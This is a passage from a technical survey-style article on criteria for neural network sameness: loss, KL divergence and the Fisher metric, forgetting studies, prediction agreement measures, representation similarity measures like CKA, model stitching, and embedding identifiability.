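Cross-entropy is also an average, so it has the same weakness. If one language model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 in two places, and another gives it 0.8 in the first and 0.3125 in the second, both have an average loss of 0.693. Dutta and colleagues found that compression changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens roughly like symmetric noise, which barely changes the average however large the noise is.

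For some losses, a network's function can change continuously while the loss stays the same. Zhao and colleagues describe a linear network whose training loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but preserves every inner product. Because different functions can have the same loss, Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a behavioral loss, the average difference between a network's outputs and those of a fixed reference network.

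### When the training loss is zero

The better two models score, the less they can disagree. Two classifiers that are right on 99 of 100 items can disagree on at most two, and two perfect classifiers can't disagree on any. Likewise, two networks with zero squared error on the training set must have equal outputs on it.

For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, each with ten target numbers, fixing the loss at a typical value above the minimum imposes one equation and leaves a level set of 999,999 dimensions. Fixing all the outputs on those examples imposes 500,000 equations and typically leaves 500,000 dimensions. Most directions within the level set therefore change some output. Zero loss is a special case in which fixing the loss also fixes all these outputs.

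Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, made this count rigorous for networks with smooth activation functions and more parameters than data points. For networks with one output, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of data points. The proof that the set isn't empty assumes that the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are data points. Much narrower networks can probably reach zero loss too, according to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020).

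Some solutions have more free dimensions than this count suggests. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) calls a set of parameters with identical outputs on the training set a "behavior manifold". Each training example has a "behavioral gradient", which describes how the output on that example changes with each parameter. An example removes a dimension from the manifold if its gradient is independent of the others. If some gradients are combinations of others, the manifold may, but need not, have extra dimensions.

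Hebbar argues that such dependence usually arises because the network discards information. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their behavioral gradients are the same for all parameters after that layer, which makes dependence more likely. ReLU units strengthen the effect by setting many gradients to zero. For example, if we add the inputs −1 and −2, both with target 0, to the one-unit network's training set, the hidden unit outputs zero for both, and small changes to the weights don't affect either output. The training set now has three examples and the network has only two parameters, but the solutions still form the curve aw = 1.

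But dependence doesn't always mean that the network has discarded information, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Suppose the one-unit network's training set instead contains x = 1 with target 1 and x = 2 with target 2. The hidden activations are w and 2w, so the network distinguishes the inputs. The behavioral gradients, (w, a) and (2w, 2a), are parallel because the second example is redundant, and the solutions again form a curve.

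Hebbar also suggested that a solution set with more dimensions should "drain" a larger region of parameter space, giving it a larger basin of attraction, so that training would tend to find it. But in his early experiments, on networks with about 20 parameters trained on four data points, the dimension of a solution set did not seem to predict well which solution training would find.

The zero-loss case has little bearing on large language models. With finite weights, cross-entropy computed from softmax probabilities never reaches zero. Language models are also usually trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. For example, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 78 tokens per parameter (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*).

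### How far equal loss carries over

Defenders of the loss criterion can reply that two networks with equal loss are interchangeable for the task on which they were scored. If the loss measures how much each mistake matters to us, and future inputs come from the same distribution, then both networks have the same expected loss on those inputs, even if they get different items wrong.

Du and colleagues found that language models with the same pretraining loss had about the same score on each of 12 tasks in English and Chinese, whatever their size and amount of training data. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. For the three models trained on the most text, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.80 on MMLU to −0.996 on the trivia test TriviaQA. On four of the harder tasks, models of every size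 scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

However, all these models shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. Chen and colleagues changed the training method instead, using an optimizer that encourages the gradients from different batches of data to point in similar directions. Their two 3-billion-parameter models had almost the same pretraining loss, 1.606 with the standard optimizer and 1.602 with the new one. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the new optimizer raised the score from 44% to 59%, but on the science questions of GPQA the score fell from 32.8% to 29.6%.

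Chen and colleagues explain how such differences can arise at equal loss by analyzing a simplified case in which the loss on each data source is a quadratic function with its own minimum. The expected loss on a new source then equals the expected training loss plus aσ²/K, where a is the curvature of the quadratics, σ² measures how far apart their minima lie, and K is the number of training sources. Two solutions with the same training loss can therefore perform differently on a new source if the minima are closer together around one of them.

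Other studies found differences between models with equal loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models outperformed smaller ones with the same pretraining loss by 2.0% to 6.9% on three kinds of artificially generated text. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that size doesn't matter, but they prompted their models directly, while the 2022 study trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during pretraining. Some had similar pretraining losses but performed differently on later tasks, and some with a lower loss did worse.

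Loss on the task's own data can also be a poor guide to quality. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four customer datasets and compared validation loss with the judgments of customer-approved evaluators. For a given model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss went with higher quality (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88), but this relationship did not carry over between model families.

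In their reply, the defenders also assume that only the average matters. Someone who replaces a model with a compressed copy may need the copy to give the same answers. When Dutta and colleagues tested compressed models in two-turn conversations, those with many changed answers did significantly worse than the originals, even though their benchmark accuracy was similar. The researchers concede that accuracy alone might suffice if the model's use closely matches the benchmark.

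## Same outputs: KL divergence and the Fisher metric

We can check whether a copy gives the same answers as its original by comparing the two networks' outputs on each input and averaging the differences. We don't need to know the correct answers, and the networks can have different architectures. The difference in average loss can be small because the copy does better on some inputs and worse on others, but differences in outputs can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

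### Two measures of difference

For networks that output numbers, Bushnaq and colleagues use the squared distance between outputs. Their behavioral loss compares a network θ with a fixed reference network θ*:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)‖²,

where the sum runs over the n inputs in the training set. It is zero exactly when the two networks agree on all of them.

For networks that output probabilities, such as language models, they suggest that KL divergence may be more suitable. For two distributions p and q over the same possible outputs y,

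KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

The expected KL divergence, D(θ), is KL(p‖q) averaged over inputs, where p is the reference network's output distribution and q is the other network's. It equals how much higher the other network's cross-entropy would be than the reference's on labels drawn at random from the reference's predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two networks give the same probabilities on every input that occurs. A KL neighborhood of the reference contains all weights for which D(θ) is at most a chosen tolerance.

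The two measures agree up to a factor of 2 if we treat a numerical output as the center of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 1. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their centers, so outputs of 1 and 1.1 have a divergence of 0.005.

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to count the ways a network's parameters can change without changing its function, and the training loss caused two problems. The first is that networks with equal loss can compute different functions. The one-unit networks (1, 1) and (2, 1) have the same loss on the single example with target 1.5, but the behavioral loss of the second relative to the first is 1.

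The second problem is that the local learning coefficient is only defined at a minimum, and researchers often study networks that are not at one. The weights (1, 1) are not a minimum of the training loss here, because increasing either weight moves the output closer to 1.5. But any weights are a minimum of the behavioral loss relative to themselves, since that loss is zero there and can't be negative.

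### What similar outputs imply about the loss

If the loss is the squared error, similar outputs guarantee a similar loss. To prove this, list a network's outputs on all n examples in one long vector v(θ), and the targets in another vector t. The training loss L(θ) is the squared distance from v(θ) to t, divided by n. The behavioral loss is the squared distance from v(θ) to v(θ*), divided by n. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from v(θ) to t is at most the length of the detour through v(θ*). Dividing by √n gives

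√L(θ) ≤ √L(θ*) + √L_B(θ).

For example, the network (1, 1) has a loss of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. If we change its output by 0.1, the square root of the new loss is at most 0.6, so the new loss is at most 0.36.

Two networks with similar losses can have different outputs, but the same triangle limits the difference: √L_B(θ) ≤ √L(θ) + √L(θ*). Two networks with very low squared errors must therefore have similar outputs. When both losses are 0.25, the behavioral loss can be as high as 1, and the network (2, 1) reaches this limit.

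No such guarantee holds for cross-entropy. As in the earlier example, the loss doubles if the reference gives the correct word a probability of 0.001 and a second model gives it 0.000001. If both models divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, the KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.006. Lowering the second model's probability further raises the loss without limit, while the divergence grows only a thousandth as fast.

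If both models always give the correct answer a probability of at least a floor c, a small D again guarantees similar average losses. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). When both probabilities are at least c, their logarithms differ by at most 1/c times the difference between the probabilities, so the average losses differ by at most √(D/2)/c. If D is 0.0002 and the floor is 0.1, they differ by at most 0.1. With a floor of 0.001, the bound is 10, which is useless in practice. Language models divide their probability among many thousands of tokens, so a realistic floor would have to be very low.

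### Deriving the Fisher matrix

KL divergence compares outputs, but we may also want to know which small changes of the weights affect it. Start at the reference weights θ and add a small change δ. Let s be the gradient of log p(y | x; θ) with respect to the weights, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order,

log p(y | x; θ + δ) − log p(y | x; θ) ≈ δᵀs + ½ δᵀHδ.

The expected KL divergence is minus the average of this difference over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the reference network.

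The probabilities p(y | x; θ) sum to 1 for any weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The gradient of each probability is p·s, so Σ p·s = 0. This means that s averages to zero, and the first-order term disappears. Differentiating Σ p·s = 0 again gives Σ p·(ssᵀ + H) = 0, so the average of −H equals the average of ssᵀ. We are left with

D(θ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = E[ssᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix. The derivation assumes that the log-probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. In a ReLU network, this assumption fails when an input makes a unit's pre-activation exactly zero.

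For Gaussian outputs with variance 1, F is the average of JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. Bushnaq and colleagues derive the same matrix, up to a constant factor, as the second derivatives of the behavioral loss. A direction in weight space has a Fisher value of zero exactly when a small step along it leaves every output unchanged to first order.

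In the one-unit network with x = 1 as the only input, the output is aw, and its derivatives with respect to a and w are w and a. F therefore has w² and a² on its diagonal and aw off it. Multiplying F by the direction (a, −w) gives zero, because this direction is tangent to the curve on which aw is constant and the function doesn't change. The direction (w, a) is perpendicular to the curve and is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue a² + w².

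A step of length r across the curve changes the output by about r√(a² + w²). To change the output by 0.1, we need a step of 0.071 at (1, 1) but only 0.010 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks compute the same function.

The Fisher metric measures the length of a small step δ as √(δᵀFδ) instead of its Euclidean length. This length doesn't depend on how we parameterize the model, because the KL divergence depends only on the output probabilities. The curve from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) has a Fisher length of zero. The eigenvalues of F do depend on the parameterization. The largest is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second, so measures of sharpness based on these eigenvalues can change too.

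### Direction, inputs, units and tolerance

KL divergence is asymmetric, so we have to choose which model comes first. Forward KL, with the reference first, is large if the new model gives a very low probability to something the reference often produces. Reverse KL, with the new model first, is large if the new model often produces something to which the reference gives a very low probability. Suppose the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the new model always produces the first. The forward KL is infinite, but the reverse KL is about 0.01. For small changes in the weights, the choice hardly matters because both directions have the same second-order term.

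We also have to choose the inputs. For a language model, this includes choosing the source of the text before each predicted token, which could be a fixed corpus or either of the two models.

Whether KL divergence is measured per token or per answer can matter too. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned 27 versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured how far each had moved from the original, using reverse KL on the new version's own answers. One version had a divergence of 4.10 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), but its answers were only about five tokens long, so the total per answer was 20.6 nats. Another had 0.09 nats per token but 40.4 nats per answer, with answers of about 553 tokens. Across all 27 versions, the rank correlation between the two units was −0.15, so which version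 counts as closest to the original depends largely on the unit.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the right tolerance an open problem and recommend choosing it to suit the question. For example, researchers who train several models on the same task with different random seeds could set the tolerance near the variation between those models.

### The quadratic approximation fails at a distance

The Fisher matrix describes only small changes. From (1, 1), a straight step of length 1 in the direction where F is zero leads to about (1.71, 0.29). The quadratic formula predicts no change in the output, but the curve aw = 1 bends away from the straight line, so the output falls from 1 to 0.5 and the true KL divergence is 0.125.

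Fine-tuning can easily take a model out of the range where a local approximation works. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how small parameter changes affect a language model's margin on a fact, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest alternative. Their linear approximation predicted the effects of new small changes with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But when they used it to predict which facts the language model would forget during fine-tuning, all five of their preregistered predictions failed. In one 0.6-billion-parameter model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the approximation.

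Adding more terms to the approximation would not solve the problem. Su and Zhang proved that two smooth systems can agree near the starting point in value and in all derivatives up to any chosen order, yet differ in how likely a later event is. Their experiments tested a linear model of margins rather than the Fisher formula, but the proof applies to any approximation built only from measurements near the starting point.

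### How far apart language models are

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the KL divergence between many pairs of models. They recorded the log-probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public training corpus. For each pair, they took the difference in log-probability on every text. Half the variance of these differences approximates the KL divergence. This estimate is symmetric, and it ignores any gap in average loss, since two models whose log-probabilities differ by the same amount on every text would have an estimated divergence of zero.

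The results are in bits per byte of text. For comparison, the researchers estimate that the texts have an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte, which is the uncertainty that even a perfect model would have.

| Models compared | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps of training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
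| Different random seeds, 410 million parameters | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 |
| 8-bit compressed model and its original | 0.44 |
| Different sizes from the same family (Pythia) | 0.48 |
| 4-bit compressed model and its original | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

A tolerance set at the variation between seeds would count two models trained separately from different random weights as the same, but would count a typical 8-bit copy as different from its original. That would surprise most people who use compressed models. The comparison is unfair, however, because the variation between seeds was measured on one small model, while the compressed copies come from 50 popular models of many kinds. A few of those models also changed much more than the rest, which raised the mean for 8-bit compression to 0.80.

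Compression also shifted related models in similar ways. Within the Llama 2 family, the changes in log-probability across texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means exactly the same direction), compared with 0.67 for nine models chosen at random. Kishino and colleagues conclude that compression causes a structured change rather than random noise. Dutta and colleagues had described its effect on single tokens as roughly symmetric noise, but a systematic shift could be too small to detect in single tokens and still add up over a whole text.

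The same study found that the outputs had nearly settled between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of training, while the weights kept drifting. The squared distance of the weights from their starting point grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The KL divergence of the outputs grew far more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.2. At that rate, training for ten times as many steps increases the divergence by a factor of only 1.6.

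Kishino and colleagues suggest that this happens because many different weights give the same function, and point to the reordering of hidden units. But reordering units usually requires a large jump in weight space, while training takes small steps. The drift more likely follows directions in which the Fisher matrix is close to zero, such as those created by rescaling.

### Reconstructing networks from their weights

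Weight distance can also fail as a target for training. In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the weights of small image classifiers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The researchers used 1,200 classifiers for each of three datasets, and every classifier had 10,853 parameters. The standard method trains the autoencoder to minimize the Euclidean distance between the original and reconstructed weights. The researchers added a behavioral loss, which is the squared difference between the outputs of the original and reconstructed classifiers on 256 training images.

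Each arrow in the table goes from the result without the behavioral loss to the result with it. Agreement is the average share of images that a classifier and its reconstruction assign to the same class.

| Dataset | Average weight distance | Agreement | Accuracy of the best reconstruction | Accuracy of the best original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 30.7 → 27.1 | 50.0% → 87.0% | 74.5% → 90.4% | 91.0% |
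| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 31.3 → 30.0 | 31.9% → 59.6% | 51.2% → 69.5% | 70.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 41.4 → 43.6 | 35.9% → 65.8% | 68.6% → 87.7% | 88.5% |

On EuroSAT, the reconstructed weights ended up slightly further from the originals, but agreement nearly doubled. The Fisher matrix helps explain this. Meynent and colleagues show that, for small errors, the gradient of the behavioral loss multiplies the error in the weights by a matrix almost identical to the average of JᵀJ. The gradient is therefore larger for errors that strongly affect the outputs, while Euclidean distance depends only on the size of the error.

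Training on outputs alone gave the worst results. Agreement fell to between 10% and 27%, compared with about 10% for choosing among ten classes at random. Since these reconstructions failed to match even the outputs, the result shows that the behavioral loss is hard to minimize without the weight term, not that outputs are a bad criterion of sameness. The researchers suggest that the weight term keeps the search near the original network.

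The choice of inputs mattered just as much. When Meynent and colleagues replaced the training images with random noise, the reconstructed classifiers did little better than guessing. They also tried replacing the squared difference with cross-entropy and with a standard loss for training one model to imitate another, but each was numerically unstable on at least one dataset.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

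Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether the change in a model's outputs or in its weights better predicts how much it forgets. They trained a small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to classify pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, in many different ways, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the network imitates given labels, and others used reinforcement learning, which rewards the network's own correct answers.

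For each candidate measure, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. R² was 0.96 for forward KL on the digits and 0.93 for reverse KL. It was only 0.34 to 0.58 for three measures of weight change, and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the hidden activations.

One of the weight measures weighted each change by the Fisher matrix, calculated on inputs from the old task, and had an R² of 0.58. For small changes, this measure should behave much like KL divergence on those inputs. Its poor result may mean that fine-tuning had moved the weights too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

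An experiment that changed the training labels further supported the link between KL divergence and forgetting. Many sets of labels are equally correct in the digit task, because any even digit is a valid answer for an image of an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues found the correct labels with the lowest KL divergence from the original network and trained a network on them. This network forgot less than the ones trained with reinforcement learning, which had forgotten less than those trained on arbitrary correct labels.

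The evidence from language models is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71 for KL divergence in experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, but they reported weight change only for the small network. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across several models, methods and tasks, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. In one case, a model with a KL divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a version with a divergence of 9.2 lost 11.9. The correlation may be weak partly because it pools different tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, divergences were in the hundreds or above on an arithmetic task but below 50 on general-knowledge questions, though forgetting was similar.

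*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation rests on only six fine-tuned models, so chance could explain much of the difference. In Davion and Rui's experiments, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the change in accuracy on old tasks was −0.19 for KL per token and −0.48 for KL per answer. Both are negative, as expected, but average accuracy on the old tasks never changed by more than 3 points, so there was little forgetting to predict.

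All these studies measured KL divergence on the new task or its training data, because nobody can list everything a large model could do before. A small divergence there doesn't guarantee that the model still does well on old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence limits how much performance on an old task can drop if the rewards are bounded and the divergence is measured on that task's inputs and text that the old model would write. Staying close to the old model on new inputs prevents forgetting only if the new inputs are similar enough to the old ones.

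## Same predictions and same internal representations

We can give a convolutional network and a transformer the same photographs to classify, then compare either their predictions or their internal activations. We can do this even though we can't subtract one network's weights from the other's.

### Comparing predictions

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate d, the share of inputs on which two networks choose different classes. Whether a given rate is high or low depends on the task. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that 0.05 is low for a difficult problem with many classes but high for an easy yes-or-no problem.

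Accuracy also limits how much two networks can disagree. If their error rates are e and e′, d can't be lower than |e − e′| or higher than e + e′ (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). One correction divides d by the error rate of one network, but the result then depends on which network we choose. Another rescales d to its possible range:

(d − |e − e′|) / (min(e + e′, 1) − |e − e′|).

This is 0 if the networks disagree as little as their error rates allow, and 1 if they disagree as much as possible.

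Cohen's kappa corrects for chance instead. To find the agreement expected by chance, p_e, we multiply the shares of inputs that the two networks assign to each class, then add up these products. If the observed agreement is p_o = 1 − d, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two spam filters each flag 5% of emails and agree on 92% of them. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. If each filter flagged half of the emails, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

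The two corrections can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of inputs from ten equally common classes, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on about 81% of inputs, mostly because both are right. Kappa is 0.79, which suggests they are similar. The range-corrected disagreement is 0.94, close to its maximum, because the classifiers share almost no mistakes. Kappa is more useful for checking whether two models track the same classes, and the range correction for checking whether they make mistakes on the same inputs.

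All these measures discard the networks' confidence. To compare predicted probabilities p and q, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. In the earlier example, one model gave two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other always produced the first answer. The forward KL divergence was infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence was about 0.003.

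Pairwise similarity can hide variation across a larger group. Suppose ten models give the same answers, except that each differs from the rest on a separate 1% of inputs. Any two models disagree on only 2% of inputs, but 10% of inputs produce a disagreement somewhere in the group. Klabunde and colleagues call the 10% figure "ambiguity".

The best argument for comparing outputs is that they have a fixed meaning. One classifier's score for "dog" corresponds to another classifier's score for "dog", so we don't have to decide which differences to ignore. Outputs are also what users receive. The main objection is that outputs don't show how a network reached its answer. Two networks may agree on every tested input but rely on different features, and then disagree on other inputs.

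Some measures partly address this objection by examining how outputs respond to changes in the input. For example, a researcher can alter an image until the first network misclassifies it, then check whether the second network misclassifies the altered image too. These measures still don't directly compare the networks' internal activations.

### Comparing activations

The strongest reason to compare representations directly is that people often reuse a network's hidden layers. For example, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a concept from the activations. Two networks with the same predictions aren't interchangeable for this purpose if the probe can read the concept from only one network's activations.

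To compare internal representations, we record the activations of one layer for N inputs in a matrix R, with one row per input and one column per unit. R′ is the corresponding matrix for the other network. Hidden units, unlike outputs, have no fixed order or meaning, so a similarity measure has to ignore some transformations.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of activations to bring it as close as possible to the other:

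d_P(R, R′) = min ‖RQ − R′‖ = √(‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2‖RᵀR′‖_*).

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. The second formula also works if the layers have different numbers of units. Rotating or reflecting a representation, or reordering its units, doesn't change the distance. Shifting or uniformly scaling it can change the distance unless we first center each column and scale both matrices to the same size.

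Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units. It compares two N-by-N tables, each of which records how similar one network's activations are for every pair of inputs. In the most common version, we center the columns of R and R′ and use the inner products K = RRᵀ and K′ = R′R′ᵀ as the tables. Then

CKA(R, R′) = tr(KK′) / √(tr(KK) · tr(K′K′)) = ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A score of 1 means that the representations are equivalent under the transformations that CKA ignores.

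Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of each network's units that correlate as strongly as possible with each other, and the score is the mean of these correlations. A fourth measure, Jaccard similarity, measures how much each input's nearest neighbors in one representation overlap with its nearest neighbors in the other.

| Measure | Reordering, rotation, reflection | Uniform scaling | Shift | Any invertible linear map |
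|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, raw activations | ignored | counted | counted | counted |
| Procrustes, centered and scaled | ignored | ignored | ignored | counted |
| CKA with inner products | ignored | ignored | ignored | counted |
| Mean CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Jaccard, neighbors by angle | ignored | ignored | counted | counted |

Researchers disagree about the last column. Klabunde and colleagues describe an argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps because the next layer could undo any such map, leaving the network's outputs unchanged. Critics reply that these maps can change how a network trains, and that if a layer has more units than there are input examples, ignoring the maps makes all full-rank representations equivalent.

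### Where the scores mislead

A small example shows how CKA and Procrustes distance can fail. A ReLU network has two hidden units and receives four inputs. Unit A's activation is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, unit B's is 1 for inputs 1 and 3, and both are otherwise 0. The network answers "yes" when B is active.

First, we multiply A's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The function stays the same, but CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.71, and the Procrustes distance after centering is 9.

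Suppose we replace B in this rescaled network with a unit that is active for inputs 1 and 4. The network now gives different answers to inputs 3 and 4, which are half of the data. CKA between the activations before and after this change is 0.9999, and the Procrustes distance is 1.4. By both measures, the harmless rescaling is a much larger change than this harmful one, because A's large activations dominate the scores even though the answer depends only on B.

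The main objection to representation measures is that their scores can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the outputs. Variants of CKA and Procrustes distance designed for ReLU networks ignore the rescaling of single units, which fixes the first error but not the second. Mean CCA handles both changes correctly here, with scores of 1 and 0.5, but it has the problem with wide layers described above.

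Scores between the extremes are also hard to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues show that the Procrustes distance between two random representations grows with the number of dimensions, and they warn that changing the activations for a single input can strongly affect CKA.

The choice of measure has affected research findings. According to *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021), widely used measures disagree on whether networks that differ only in random initialization learn similar representations. The paper proposes that a good measure should respond to changes that affect a network's function and not to others.

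*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended such testing to 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven graph, text and image datasets. Two of its six tests check whether differences in representation track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use models or layers whose relative similarity the researchers think they know. For example, they trained groups of models on data with an artificial feature that predicted the label more reliably for some groups than for others, and expected models to be more similar within a group than between groups.

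No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the outputs for one architecture and dataset per domain. In each case, the researchers compared all pairs among ten models that differed only in random seed. Higher values mean that pairs with more similar representations more consistently had more similar outputs.

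| Measure | Graph network | Language model (BERT) | Vision model (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes, centered and scaled | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

Even the better measures correlate only moderately with output differences. Low correlations aren't necessarily failures, since networks can produce similar outputs from different representations. The tests with known groups are more troubling because CKA's success depended on the model. When the groups differed in how reliably the artificial feature revealed the label, CKA separated them perfectly for the graph and vision models in the table's settings, scoring 1.00. For BERT, it scored 0.38 and no measure exceeded 0.64. Interpreting a CKA score therefore requires a baseline from the same kind of model and task.

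### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. We take the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, and join them with a small map g, the stitching layer:

stitched(x) = B_last(g(A_first(x))).

We freeze the weights of A and B and train only g, using either the correct labels or B's outputs as targets. If the stitched network is about as accurate as B, A's activations contain the information B's last layers need, in a form that g can convert. Usually g is a linear map, applied separately to each token in a transformer or at each position in the image in a convolutional network. We can also calculate a linear g without gradient descent by finding the map that best predicts B's activations from A's.

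Stitching gives the right result in both parts of the four-input example. A linear g can undo the tenfold rescaling, so the stitched network loses no accuracy. But if we feed the hidden activations of the network with the replaced unit through g into the original output layer, no linear g lets the stitched network classify more than three of the four inputs correctly.

The main weakness of stitching is that the result depends on g. If g is too simple, it may miss a correspondence between the representations, and if it is too flexible, it may solve part of the task itself, especially if we train it on the correct labels. Klabunde and colleagues add that training g takes more computation than evaluating a formula, and that randomness in this training makes the results less stable. A fair comparison also requires stitching both ways, because A's activations may contain everything B needs while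 B's lack something that A needs.

### When similar outputs force similar representations

For the last hidden layer, exactly equal outputs can determine the representation up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

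where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the last hidden representation of input x, called the embedding, and g(y) is a vector for label y, called the unembedding. Both have M dimensions. The family includes language models that predict the next token and many classifiers.

The proof of the exact result is short. Choose a reference label y₀. For any other label,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

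If two models give the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must also be equal. Take M labels and put the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If L is invertible,

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x),

so a single linear map relates the two representations. A "diversity" condition, that the embeddings and the unembeddings each span all M dimensions, guarantees that we can choose labels for which L is invertible and that the resulting map is invertible too. Language models can easily meet this condition, since they have far more tokens than dimensions. The models may have different architectures, but their last representations must have the same number of dimensions.

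The result can fail when the KL divergence is small but not zero. Nielsen and colleagues show this with two models. In the first, the unembeddings all have length ρ but point in different directions, and each input's embedding is closest in angle to the unembedding of its most probable label. In the second, the labels swap places and each input's embedding moves with its label. As ρ grows, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same label for each input, so the KL divergence approaches zero. But the clusters of embeddings are in a different order, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

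In their simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so the ranking of very unlikely labels barely affects it, but the geometry of the embeddings depends on those labels as much as on the likely ones.

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this effect in trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings. In one classifier, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs differed substantially. This pair shows that models with nearly equal loss can have different representations, but the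 evidence for models with nearly equal outputs comes from the constructed example.

A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits, each shifted to average zero, then the squared logit distance is

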